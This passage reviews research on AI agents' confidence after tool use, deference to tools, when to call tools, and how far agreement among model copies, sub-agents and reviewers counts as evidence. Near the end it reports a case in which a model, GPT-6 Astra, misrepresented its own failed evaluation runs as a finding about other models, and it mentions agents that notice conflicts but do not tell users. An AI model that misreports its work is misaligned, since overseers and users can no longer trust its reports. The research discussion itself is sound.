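Yang and colleagues had little success training agents to reject false tool returns. Others have tried to teach more general skills, such as judging how likely an answer reached with a tool's help is to be right, or deciding whether to call the tool at all.

### Confidence after searching and after running code

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a tool changes how confident a model is in its wrong answers. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is small by current standards at three billion parameters. The model answered questions without tools, then with a tool described in the prompt, and finally with the tool after reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics.

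The measure, mean confidence on incorrect predictions, averages the model's stated confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so the three averages cover the same questions. A model that could always detect its own errors would score close to zero.

With search, the average on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, rose from 0.879 without tools to 0.901 with prompting and 0.948 after training. With code, the average on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.968 to 0.915 and then to 0.868. Xuan and colleagues found the same pattern on another set of factual questions and two more sets of mathematics problems.

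They attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often crashes, which is a clear sign of a mistake. A search engine nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. The results also tend to share words with the query, which makes them look relevant. The model may also treat the search itself as due diligence.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the tool and the subject changed together. Code execution can also fail silently, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

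Higher confidence in wrong answers also doesn't always mean worse calibration. Training with search also raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, and a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should become more confident in all of them when its accuracy nearly triples. The bigger problem is that the model was far too confident throughout. Even the trained code agent, the least overconfident on AIME 2024, averaged 87% confidence on problems it got wrong.

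### Paying for accuracy and honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence, q, which runs from 0 to 1:

reward for a correct answer = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂q²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how strongly confidence affects the score. If both are 1, a wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. A correct answer scores 1.99 at 90% confidence and 1.19 at 10%.

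When the two constants are equal, an agent earns the most points on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, it earns an average of 0.96 points by stating 60% and 0.87 by stating 90%.

An earlier reward gave one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracted the squared difference between the agent's confidence and that score. This also encourages honesty, but correct and wrong answers both score 0 when given with zero confidence. An honest agent with a 20% chance of solving a problem can expect only 0.04 points for trying, so it loses almost nothing by giving any wrong answer with zero confidence instead. Under the new reward with both constants at 1, the same attempt has an expected reward of 0.24. On Natural Questions, the 3B model's accuracy was 22.3% after training with the earlier reward, compared with 43.1% after ordinary training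 and 45.5% with the new reward.

To measure calibration, Xuan and colleagues sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The new reward reduced this calibration error by 23% to 68% compared with ordinary training, depending on the model and the questions. The largest reduction, from 0.610 to 0.192, was for the 3B model on factual questions outside its training set. Its accuracy on these questions also rose, from 34.8% to 36.6%.

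For the same model and questions, the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one rose from 70% to 76%. Lowering every confidence score by the same amount would have left that chance unchanged. The improvement in calibration also carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. In mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on an easier set of problems, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024.

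Xuan and colleagues tested models of three to seven billion parameters on short-answer questions and did not plant errors in the tools. An agent that learns how confident to be when search results are usually reliable could still be badly overconfident when they aren't. But the skill would address one failure that Yang and colleagues found, where agents notice a conflict and don't tell the user, because a stated confidence of, say, 40% would warn the user that the answer may be wrong.

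Other methods assess confidence at different points. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the record of an agent's whole run, which can include failed calls and noisy data, to estimate whether its final output is right. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward that ties confidence to correctness in the decision to call a tool.

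### An agent that copied its tool

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a tool that was often wrong but came with a warning signal. The agents had to sort scientific papers into 40 subjects, and the tool was a graph neural network, a model trained to classify papers using their citation links. An agent could call the tool for a subject label with a confidence figure. Separate calls returned an anomaly score, which the prompt described as higher when the label was more likely to be wrong, and the probability of links to particular papers.

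The largest agent, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer as the classifier 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the group of papers. Only 17% to 37% of its answers matched those it gave without tools. It could make up to six tool calls per paper, but in 83% of cases it made just one, reading the label and never the anomaly score.

The table shows accuracy for papers grouped by how many of their neighbours (papers linked to them by citation) share their subject. In the third column, the agent had a different tool, which looked up the known subjects of up to ten neighbours. The last column counts a paper as correct if the agent got it right in any of the three conditions.

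| Neighbours in the same subject | Agent with the classifier | Agent with neighbours' subjects | Agent without tools | Best choice in hindsight |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Under 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

An agent that had to rely on one source for every paper should have copied the classifier. Across the three groups combined, the agent was right 48% of the time with the classifier, about 45% with its neighbours' subjects and 26% without tools. It could do better only by working out when to rely on something other than the classifier.

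### Why the gate gave no overall gain

Wang and Vemuri tried to make that choice with a gate, a rule outside the agent that picks a source for each paper. If a large enough share of a paper's neighbours had the same known subject, the gate used the answer based on neighbours. Otherwise it kept the classifier's answer.

This raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the group where most neighbours shared the paper's subject, but lowered it from 29% to 18% where few did and from 44% to 41% in the group in between. Overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. The gate measures whether the neighbours resemble one another, not whether they resemble the paper, so it can't distinguish a mathematics paper cited only by biologists from a biology paper.

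A better rule might have used more information, so Wang and Vemuri estimated how much any rule could gain from four standard features: agreement among the neighbours, disagreement between sources of evidence about them, the number of links and the classifier's confidence. They grouped papers with similar features, found which source did best in each group and applied those choices to papers they had held back. Choosing the best source for every paper in hindsight would have added 17.5 percentage points to the agent's accuracy. Their two methods added 2.7 and 5.6 points, about a sixth and a third of that gain. On a second set of documents, from Wikipedia, the methods achieved 12% to 14% of the possible gain.

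The hindsight figure overstates what an agent could achieve because it counts lucky guesses. The four features also left out the anomaly score, so the study doesn't show whether the agent would have done better by reading that score.

The finding about deference also has limits. The prompt told agents to consult tools before answering, and none of the models had more than about seven billion parameters. Two models from other families, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the classifier only 53% and 60% of the time. Both were less accurate than the classifier alone, scoring 32% and 36% compared with its 49%.

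A gate can work when it has the information it needs. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics models trained to write and run code. These models often kept their own wrong answer when the tool's was correct. In one example, the interpreter returned the correct answer, 17, but the model kept the 18 it had reached by reasoning. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors for every model and problem set that Xu and colleagues analysed.

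The gate measures how confident a model was in the code it wrote. It takes the highest probability the model gave to any option for each token, then calculates the geometric mean over the whole program, which low values pull down more than they would an ordinary mean. For example, three tokens at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50 average 0.79 rather than 0.83. If the result is above a threshold, the scaffold prompts the model to accept the tool's output. If not, it prompts the model to use the output to reconsider its reasoning and code. The gate raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models.

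The gate works because the quality of a sound interpreter's output depends on the code, and the model's token probabilities hold some information about the code. They hold no information about the interpreter, so if it multiplied every result by 1.3, the gate would still have the model accept the output whenever the code looked good.

### Whether stronger models defer more

Wang and Vemuri report that more capable models defer more to the tool. On average, a model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the classifier 60% of the time, one with three billion 97%, and one with seven billion 98%. An even smaller model could hardly use the tool. Nearly all of the increase comes between 1.5 and three billion parameters, and the difference between three and seven billion is within the noise.

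Most of Yang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The table shows how often each model adopted a plausible but false tool output, with the larger model's rate first.

| Models compared | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3, 235B and 30B | 75.7% / 81.9% | 38.6% / 42.2% | 37.9% / 52.2% |
| The same with extended reasoning | 57.7% / 63.1% | 35.5% / 32.5% | 19.2% / 39.4% |
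| Gemma 4, 31B and 12B | 66.0% / 78.9% | 22.5% / 61.4% | 20.4% / 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS, 120B and 20B | 77.2% / 81.4% | 28.6% / 54.9% | 58.0% / 54.6% |

The larger model accepted false tool outputs less often in ten of the twelve comparisons. This need not contradict the graph study, which measured agreement with all of the classifier's answers, right or wrong. A model that gets better at using a tool will agree with it more often. Once it can use the tool well, making it larger may help mainly by giving it knowledge that contradicts false outputs. A 7B model sorting obscure papers has little such knowledge.

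Larger models may also be better at reading cues, whether or not the cues are reliable. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a recent-looking date on stale notes increased agents' reliance on them by 30 percentage points more in an 8B-parameter model than in a 0.6B one. The larger models read the dates correctly, which contributed to their reliance on the stale notes. But when a label identified the current context, the 8B model stopped relying on the stale note altogether. If this holds for tools, a stronger agent would defer more to a tool that looks authoritative and less to one with visible signs of error. No experiment has yet tested this with the same tool across the full range of model sizes.

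### Calling tools only when necessary

An agent can't be misled by a tool it doesn't call. In *Position*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should call external tools only when "epistemically necessary", meaning when they can't complete a task reliably by reasoning from what they know and have in context. For example, an agent that knows Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas both composed operas shouldn't search to confirm it.

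In the simplest version of the rule, the agent estimates its chance of succeeding without tools. It keeps reasoning if the estimate is at or above a threshold, α, and otherwise calls a tool. The threshold can be higher where mistakes are more serious, and the estimate changes as the agent learns more during a task.

Wang and colleagues say the rule saves time and also protects the agent's development, because an agent that delegates problems it could solve gets no practice and its reasoning on them doesn't improve. This argument applies to training, however. A deployed agent with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from doing its own arithmetic unless a developer later trains a model on a record of that work.

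As a guide to accuracy, the rule leaves out the quality of the tool. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of a tenth root and its threshold is 85%. The rule tells it not to run an interpreter that is almost always right and costs next to nothing. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give a condition that compares the two options. An agent should call a tool when

P(right with the tool) − P(right without it) > extra cost of the call ÷ value of a right answer

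Both rules require the agent to know how likely it is to succeed alone. Zeng and colleagues tested this by having models attempt mathematics problems 1,024 times without tools, then counting how often they called a code interpreter when they had one. The models did not consistently make fewer calls on problems they solved more often without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on those it solved more than 90% of the time alone. It often made no call on some problems that it almost never solved alone.

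Models have some self-knowledge but use it poorly. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, found that models called tools slightly more often on questions they would have got wrong without them, by a median of 5.6 percentage points. They also inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" into the models' reasoning. Compared with the confident sentence, the doubtful one raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 points in nine open models, and by 53 to 70 points in two larger models.

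The inserted sentences did not depend on whether the model could answer the question, so a model with good self-knowledge should often have overridden them. Only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's ability, about two points better than chance. A well-calibrated confidence signal may therefore help little unless the model also learns to combine it with what it knows about the question. Even when the prompt offered a free expert that always answered correctly, models still answered 19% to 96% of questions themselves.

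Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to use a tool. Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding only correct final answers increased one 7B model's tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem, since the reward didn't penalize unnecessary calls. Subtracting 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer cut calls by about two thirds in a 7B model and lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. They also trained models to prefer solutions with few calls, based on measurements of what each model could solve without tools. This cut calls by 82.8% in one model and 22.7% in another, while accuracy rose slightly. All of these experiments used math problems and a working interpreter, a setting where success without tools is easy to measure. To train an agent this way on questions about Marrowby's boundaries, a developer would first need to know the right answers.

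### Learning how far to rely on a partner

An agent can learn how reliable a source is by working with it over a longer job. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 simulated collaborations with imperfect partners. In each, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate work, check it, help the partner or take over. The prompt stated the costs and the rules behind the partner's performance, so Chu and Huang could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost over the remaining stages.

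OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 96.9% of the scenarios, while the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. The best current models can evidently work out how much to rely on a partner when they have the relevant probabilities, but outside a simulation an agent usually has to estimate those probabilities.

The other models often paid for tests they did not need. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to skip testing, but the seven models bought 108 of a possible 224 tests. Of those 108, 61 could not have improved any later decision. In another case, a test cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it.

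Some models that tested too much also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, reserving the routes suggested by two advisers had an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one. But reserving both revealed only whether at least one route had worked, while relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right. Over all three stages, relying on one had the lower total cost, 8.681 compared with 9.282. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the lower immediate cost in 14 of 15 such scenarios, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 15. In seven comparable scenarios that offered the same information as an explicit audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time.

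In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence so far, so the models didn't have to infer the partner's reliability. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six but made three new ones.

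## What agreement among copies shows

An agent that doubts an answer can put the same question to a copy and see whether the two agree. Developers have used a version of this check since March 2022, when *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method called self-consistency. It has three steps:

1. prompt a model to reason in writing before it answers;
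2. have it answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, so that each attempt can reason differently;
3. set the reasoning aside and return the most common final answer.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method's early gains in accuracy, made without further training, were 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and 11.0 points on a second collection, SVAMP.

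The attempts are copies in the strictest sense, because they share their weights and their whole context and differ only by chance.

### The jury theorem

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter is right with probability p, and the voters' errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. If p is above 50%, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100%. If p is below 50%, a larger group does worse. At p = 80%, a majority of three voters is right 90% of the time and a majority of nine 98% of the time.

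Independence matters even with two voters. Suppose an agent and its copy are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. They agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 64 times in 68, or 94% of the time.

Now suppose the copy repeats the agent's answer three-quarters of the time and otherwise answers independently. It then agrees with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95 if the agent is right and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80 if the agent is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so agreement moves the odds that the agent is right from 4:1 to 4.75:1. This raises the agent's confidence from 80% to only about 83%.

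| Outcome over 100 questions | Independent errors | Copy repeats three times in four |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Both right | 64 | 76 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Only the agent right | 16 | 4 |
| Only the copy right | 16 | 4 |
| Confidence after agreement | 94% | 83% |

The copy is equally accurate in both columns, but its agreement is weaker evidence in the second because it would also have agreed with most of the agent's mistakes. An agent therefore needs to know how often a copy repeats its mistakes, which it can't learn from the copy's overall accuracy.

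### Counting effective votes

For larger groups, a standard formula converts N votes with error correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula for the effective number of independent estimates comes from averaging. If each estimate has an error variance of v, the average of N independent estimates has a variance of v/N. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is instead v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, the same as for a smaller number of independent estimates, N/(1 + (N − 1)r). The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes.

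Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more votes can't raise that total above 1/r, where r is the correlation, or about 3.3 in this case. In the example above, the correlation is 0.75, so the agent and its copy together count as about 1.14 votes.

Real correlations can be even higher. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates. They measured each error in orders of magnitude. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent answers with no shared bias would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. The models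 had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and answered with their separate reasoning modes off, so stronger models may do better. The questions suit averaging in one respect, though, because overestimates can cancel out underestimates.

### Independent draws from the same bias

Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that on any given question, knowing one copy's deviation from the model's average answer barely helped predict another's. The copies were independent in that sense, but their answers all scattered around the same wrong value.

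Philosophers have made a similar distinction about juries. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors who see the same evidence are not independent in Condorcet's sense, because misleading evidence misleads them all. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* therefore proposes a weaker condition, that votes be independent given everything that influences all the voters. For copies with the same context, these shared influences include the weights, the prompt and the question.

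The weaker condition is believable, but it makes the theorem's other premise harder to accept, because voters must now be more likely right than wrong on each particular question, including misleading ones. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence.

A vote among many copies finds the answer that the model gives most often. Suppose a model picks the right option on a four-option question 30% of the time and a particular wrong option 45% of the time. A large vote will almost always choose that wrong option, so it is right less often than a single attempt.

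This happens often on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), Bahuguna tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science problems. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other problems were larger. The harmed problems include some that the model was already unlikely to get right, where its chance could fall only a little. The largest drops were 47 percentage points for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

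### What a wrong consensus consists of

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ordinary preferences among answers can explain why its copies agree strongly on a wrong one. They used existing data in which three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had answered each question 50 times per run. From some of the runs, they estimated how often a model answered each question correctly and how its wrong answers were distributed. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the resulting wrong majorities with those in the remaining runs.

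On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it reproduced 59% to 78%. When Zhang and colleagues then sampled five open models under one fixed procedure, the simulation accounted for nearly all of the agreement on both question sets. The unexplained agreement for GPT-4.1 may come from the original data, which 53 graduate students collected using their own prompts.

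So in most cases, the model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer to the question, which every copy shares, is enough to explain a strong wrong consensus. The decomposition doesn't show where that tendency comes from.

### Reasoning and repeated errors

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) examined how reasoning before answering affects voting among a model's repeated answers, using 74,944 answers to problems from five benchmarks. The main comparison used two Qwen3 models, with eight and 32 billion parameters, that can run with reasoning on or off. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode with the same weights, so reasoning was the only difference between the modes.

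Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the rate rose from 38% to 51%, and the number of different answers fell from 522 to 339. Reasoning also makes models more accurate, so they got different sets of problems wrong with and without it. When Althoubi compared only problems that models often got wrong both ways, reasoning still raised the rate in all nine comparisons with enough data.

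Overall, voting helped reasoning models only slightly less, though one would expect a larger drop. With reasoning, the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight attempts were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On the other problems, voting can rarely make the answer worse. On the 500 mathematics problems, going from one attempt to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

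Giving more weight to more confident attempts didn't solve the problem of shared errors. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote.

### How far to trust a strong majority

Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. In Althoubi's data, a randomly chosen right answer from the smaller reasoning model had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time on the 500 mathematics problems and 81% on the other sets.

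Even if agreement ranks answers well, 80% agreement doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the source of the students' data, Ding (2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts at a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Three Claude models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, showed a similar pattern in a smaller test. The most consistent, Claude Opus 4.7, was wrong on 36% of the questions where at least 80% of its attempts agreed. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys.

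Some of the agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and had the models answer them again. The winning answer stayed the same across three orders on only 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for its smaller version. An agent that consults a copy on a multiple-choice question should therefore give the copy the options in a different order.

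### When copies add information

Copies help catch random slips. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish slips, which vary from attempt to attempt, from gaps in knowledge, which produce the same failure each time. If an agent occasionally drops a digit when working out a tenth root, a few copies will expose the mistake. But if it wrongly calculates annual growth by dividing total growth by ten, the copies will probably repeat the error.

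Agreement also tends to be stronger evidence when many wrong answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match. If the answer is a number, two independent wrong answers might match only one time in a hundred. For an agent and a copy that are each right 80% of the time, agreement would then raise confidence to over 99.9%. But if wrong answers match half the time, as they did for the smaller Qwen3 model on the 500 mathematics problems, agreement raises confidence to 97%, even assuming that the two go wrong on questions independently.

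Copies can also add information by looking at different evidence. For example, a copy that starts without the council's count for Marrowby might find the census office's table. But if the copies could read one another's answers, their errors would have another common cause.

Changing only the instructions seems to do much less. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b eight times on each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems in an AI competition and chose the final answers by vote. With one standard prompt for all the attempts, the model averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs. Three runs that divided the attempts among different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, scored 40, 40 and 38, which is within the normal variation between runs. Most of the strategies scored lower than the standard prompt when used alone, so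 any gain in variety came with weaker attempts.

Nitarach argues that random sampling had already made the errors independent, so varying the prompts had nothing left to improve. The evidence is a set of negative correlations, but for any problem with both right and wrong attempts, the formula behind them always gives −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts, or about −0.14 for eight attempts. The finding that varied prompts didn't help still holds, but the study doesn't show how correlated the errors were.

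The right answer was often among the attempts even when the vote missed it. The competition's hosts report that the same model solved about 45 or 46 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, while Nitarach's best vote solved 42. Some of that gap comes from the larger number of attempts, and the rest from problems where a wrong answer got more votes than the right one. To recover those right answers, an agent needs a way to check answers other than counting them.

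### What disagreement shows

If an agent and its copy give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. In the earlier example, disagreement lowers the agent's confidence from 80% to 50% in both columns of the table. When the copy usually repeats the agent, agreement raises it from 80% to less than 83%. An agent should expect a copy to agree, so it learns little from agreement.

Disagreement is also less common when errors are correlated. Over 100 questions, the independent copy disagrees on 32 and exposes 16 of the agent's 20 mistakes. The copy that repeats answers disagrees on eight and exposes four. An agent that checked only the answers this second copy disagreed with would miss the other 16 mistakes.

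In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) used disagreement among one model's repeated answers to decide when to consult another model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each multiple-choice question about a short video three times. If all three answers matched, the system kept that answer. If they differed, as they did on about a fifth of the questions, it used the answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which saw still frames from the video.

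On 1,001 questions, this raised accuracy to 68.4%, from 67.0% for Gemini's best single run. On a separate set of 172 questions, it reached 82.0%, compared with 80.2% for the best run and 77.4% for a vote among all three. Saluru concludes that voting hurt. But the vote scored less than one point below the average of the three runs, a difference of one or two questions, so there is better evidence that voting didn't help than that it did harm.

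Disagreement can also show when further attempts are worthwhile. In a simulation on Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once the attempts reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples and was right just as often as a vote among all 50.

### Whether different models are more independent

A different model is usually a better check than a copy, but the two models' errors are still far from independent. In the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, errors from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, compared with 0.906 within one model. At those correlations, thirty answers from thirty different models would count as 1.65 independent votes, and thirty answers from one model would count as 1.10. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

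Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer was correct if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine judgements were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of sentences that people also disagreed about.

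Unanimity among the nine was still informative. The average model was right about 68% of the time, but when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The agent should not treat their agreement as near-certainty, though, as it could if the nine judges were independent.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

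Part of the vote's shortfall comes from counting weak models equally with strong ones, since the weakest scored only 57.7%. But 15 independent voters with these accuracies would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, so shared errors must account for much of the shortfall. The vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

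Manrique and colleagues also report that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and infer that the models collectively had the knowledge. That figure is weak evidence, because 15 random guessers would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

High correlations can also arise for reasons other than shared bias. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of the 0.77 reflects the events themselves. The human figures also come from different questions, so the comparison is not direct.

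Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee a more independent check. Across several hundred models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to share wrong answers if they had the same developer or architecture, but also if both were accurate. In the legal study, the strongest models resembled one another more than they resembled weaker models from the same company. An agent choosing a model for a second opinion therefore tends to face a trade-off between accuracy and independence.

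Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify suitable pairs in advance. Using 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, they measured how many patterns two models share by how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten the other's. They then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Shared wrong answers exceeded chance by about half as much in the least similar pairs as in the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the open-ended answers predicted almost nothing by themselves, so two models that seem to have different opinions may still make the same mistakes.

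## Copies as sub-agents, reviewers and debaters

An agent can at least compare answers when several copies work on the same question, but if it hands part of a task to one copy and doesn't do that part itself, it has nothing to compare the result with. An agent can also ask a copy to review work, or let several copies read one another's answers and revise their own.

### What a report leaves out

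A sub-agent usually gives its parent, the agent that launched it, a conclusion without the evidence or failed attempts behind it. Suppose Marrowby absorbed a village in 2018, and 6,000 of the 61,000 people counted in 2020 lived in that village. Growth within the old boundaries would then be about 1.0% a year, half of what the agent computed. The sub-agent checking the boundaries finds no mention of a change in the council minutes for the first six years of the decade and gets an error when it tries to open the rest.

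| Stage | Claim at this stage | What could stop the error |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sub-agent's search | No change in six of the ten years | Looking for another source on the last four |
| Sub-agent's report | The boundaries did not change | Listing the records that would not open |
| Parent's summary | 2.0% a year, boundaries unchanged, test passed | Asking which years the search covered |
| Final answer | Marrowby grew by 2.0% a year | Telling the user that four years are unchecked |

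The user's test uses both counts without checking them, so it can't catch the error. Checking also gets harder at each stage. The sub-agent saw the error message, but by the time the parent writes the final answer, nothing in its context suggests that any records were missing.

The missing detail affects how much the parent should trust the report, but a sub-agent would write the same sentence after a partial search as after a fuller one. Suppose the parent was already 80% sure that the boundaries had stayed the same, and a change was equally likely in any year. A search of six years out of ten would miss 40% of changes, so a report of no change should raise the parent's confidence to 91%. If a fuller search would miss only 5% of changes, the same report should raise it to almost 99%.

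A real example comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. People were grading the work in this test, but a parent agent that received only the finding could not have told a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. The token limit and a few of the blank outputs would have given it enough reason to question the finding.

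### Notes for a later instance

A summary that an agent leaves for its successor has the same weakness, which is harder to fix in this case. A parent agent can often ask its sub-agent another question, but after compaction, the context needed to answer a successor's question may be gone.

Qualifications are easily lost when findings are repeatedly shortened. "No change in the minutes I could open" becomes "no change found", then "boundaries unchanged". Each version is a reasonable shortening of the one before, but the last is a different claim. Small losses add up over a long job. If each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has only a 59% chance of surviving five compactions.

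In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured a related failure, context omission, where an agent fails to use something already established that it needs for the current step. They ran single agents and teams in 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software engineering. The rate of context omission was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, which had their whole history in one context. It was 24.1% for teams whose members worked separately, but 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work and combines the results.

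So passing information through reports doesn't necessarily mean that more of it goes unused, because an agent can also overlook details in a long context. This is only indirect evidence about handovers, though, since the teams divided up a task rather than replacing an agent's history with a summary. A successor would still benefit from a note that the search for boundary changes covered only six years.

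### How errors grow in a team

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of what a check is worth. An agent divides a task into n parts, each of which goes wrong with probability p, and the final answer fails if any error survives. If the parent catches a share d of the errors, then

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If an answer has ten parts, each with a 5% error rate, it fails 40% of the time when nobody checks. If the parent catches three-quarters of the errors, it fails 12% of the time. These figures hold only if errors in different parts are independent, which is an optimistic assumption for copies.

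Kim and colleagues compared four kinds of team with a single agent, giving every system the same total budget of reasoning tokens. They also analysed the record of each run, called a trace, to estimate how much errors grew during the work.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns | Error growth in the trace |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, results combined | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
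| Agents that exchange messages | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
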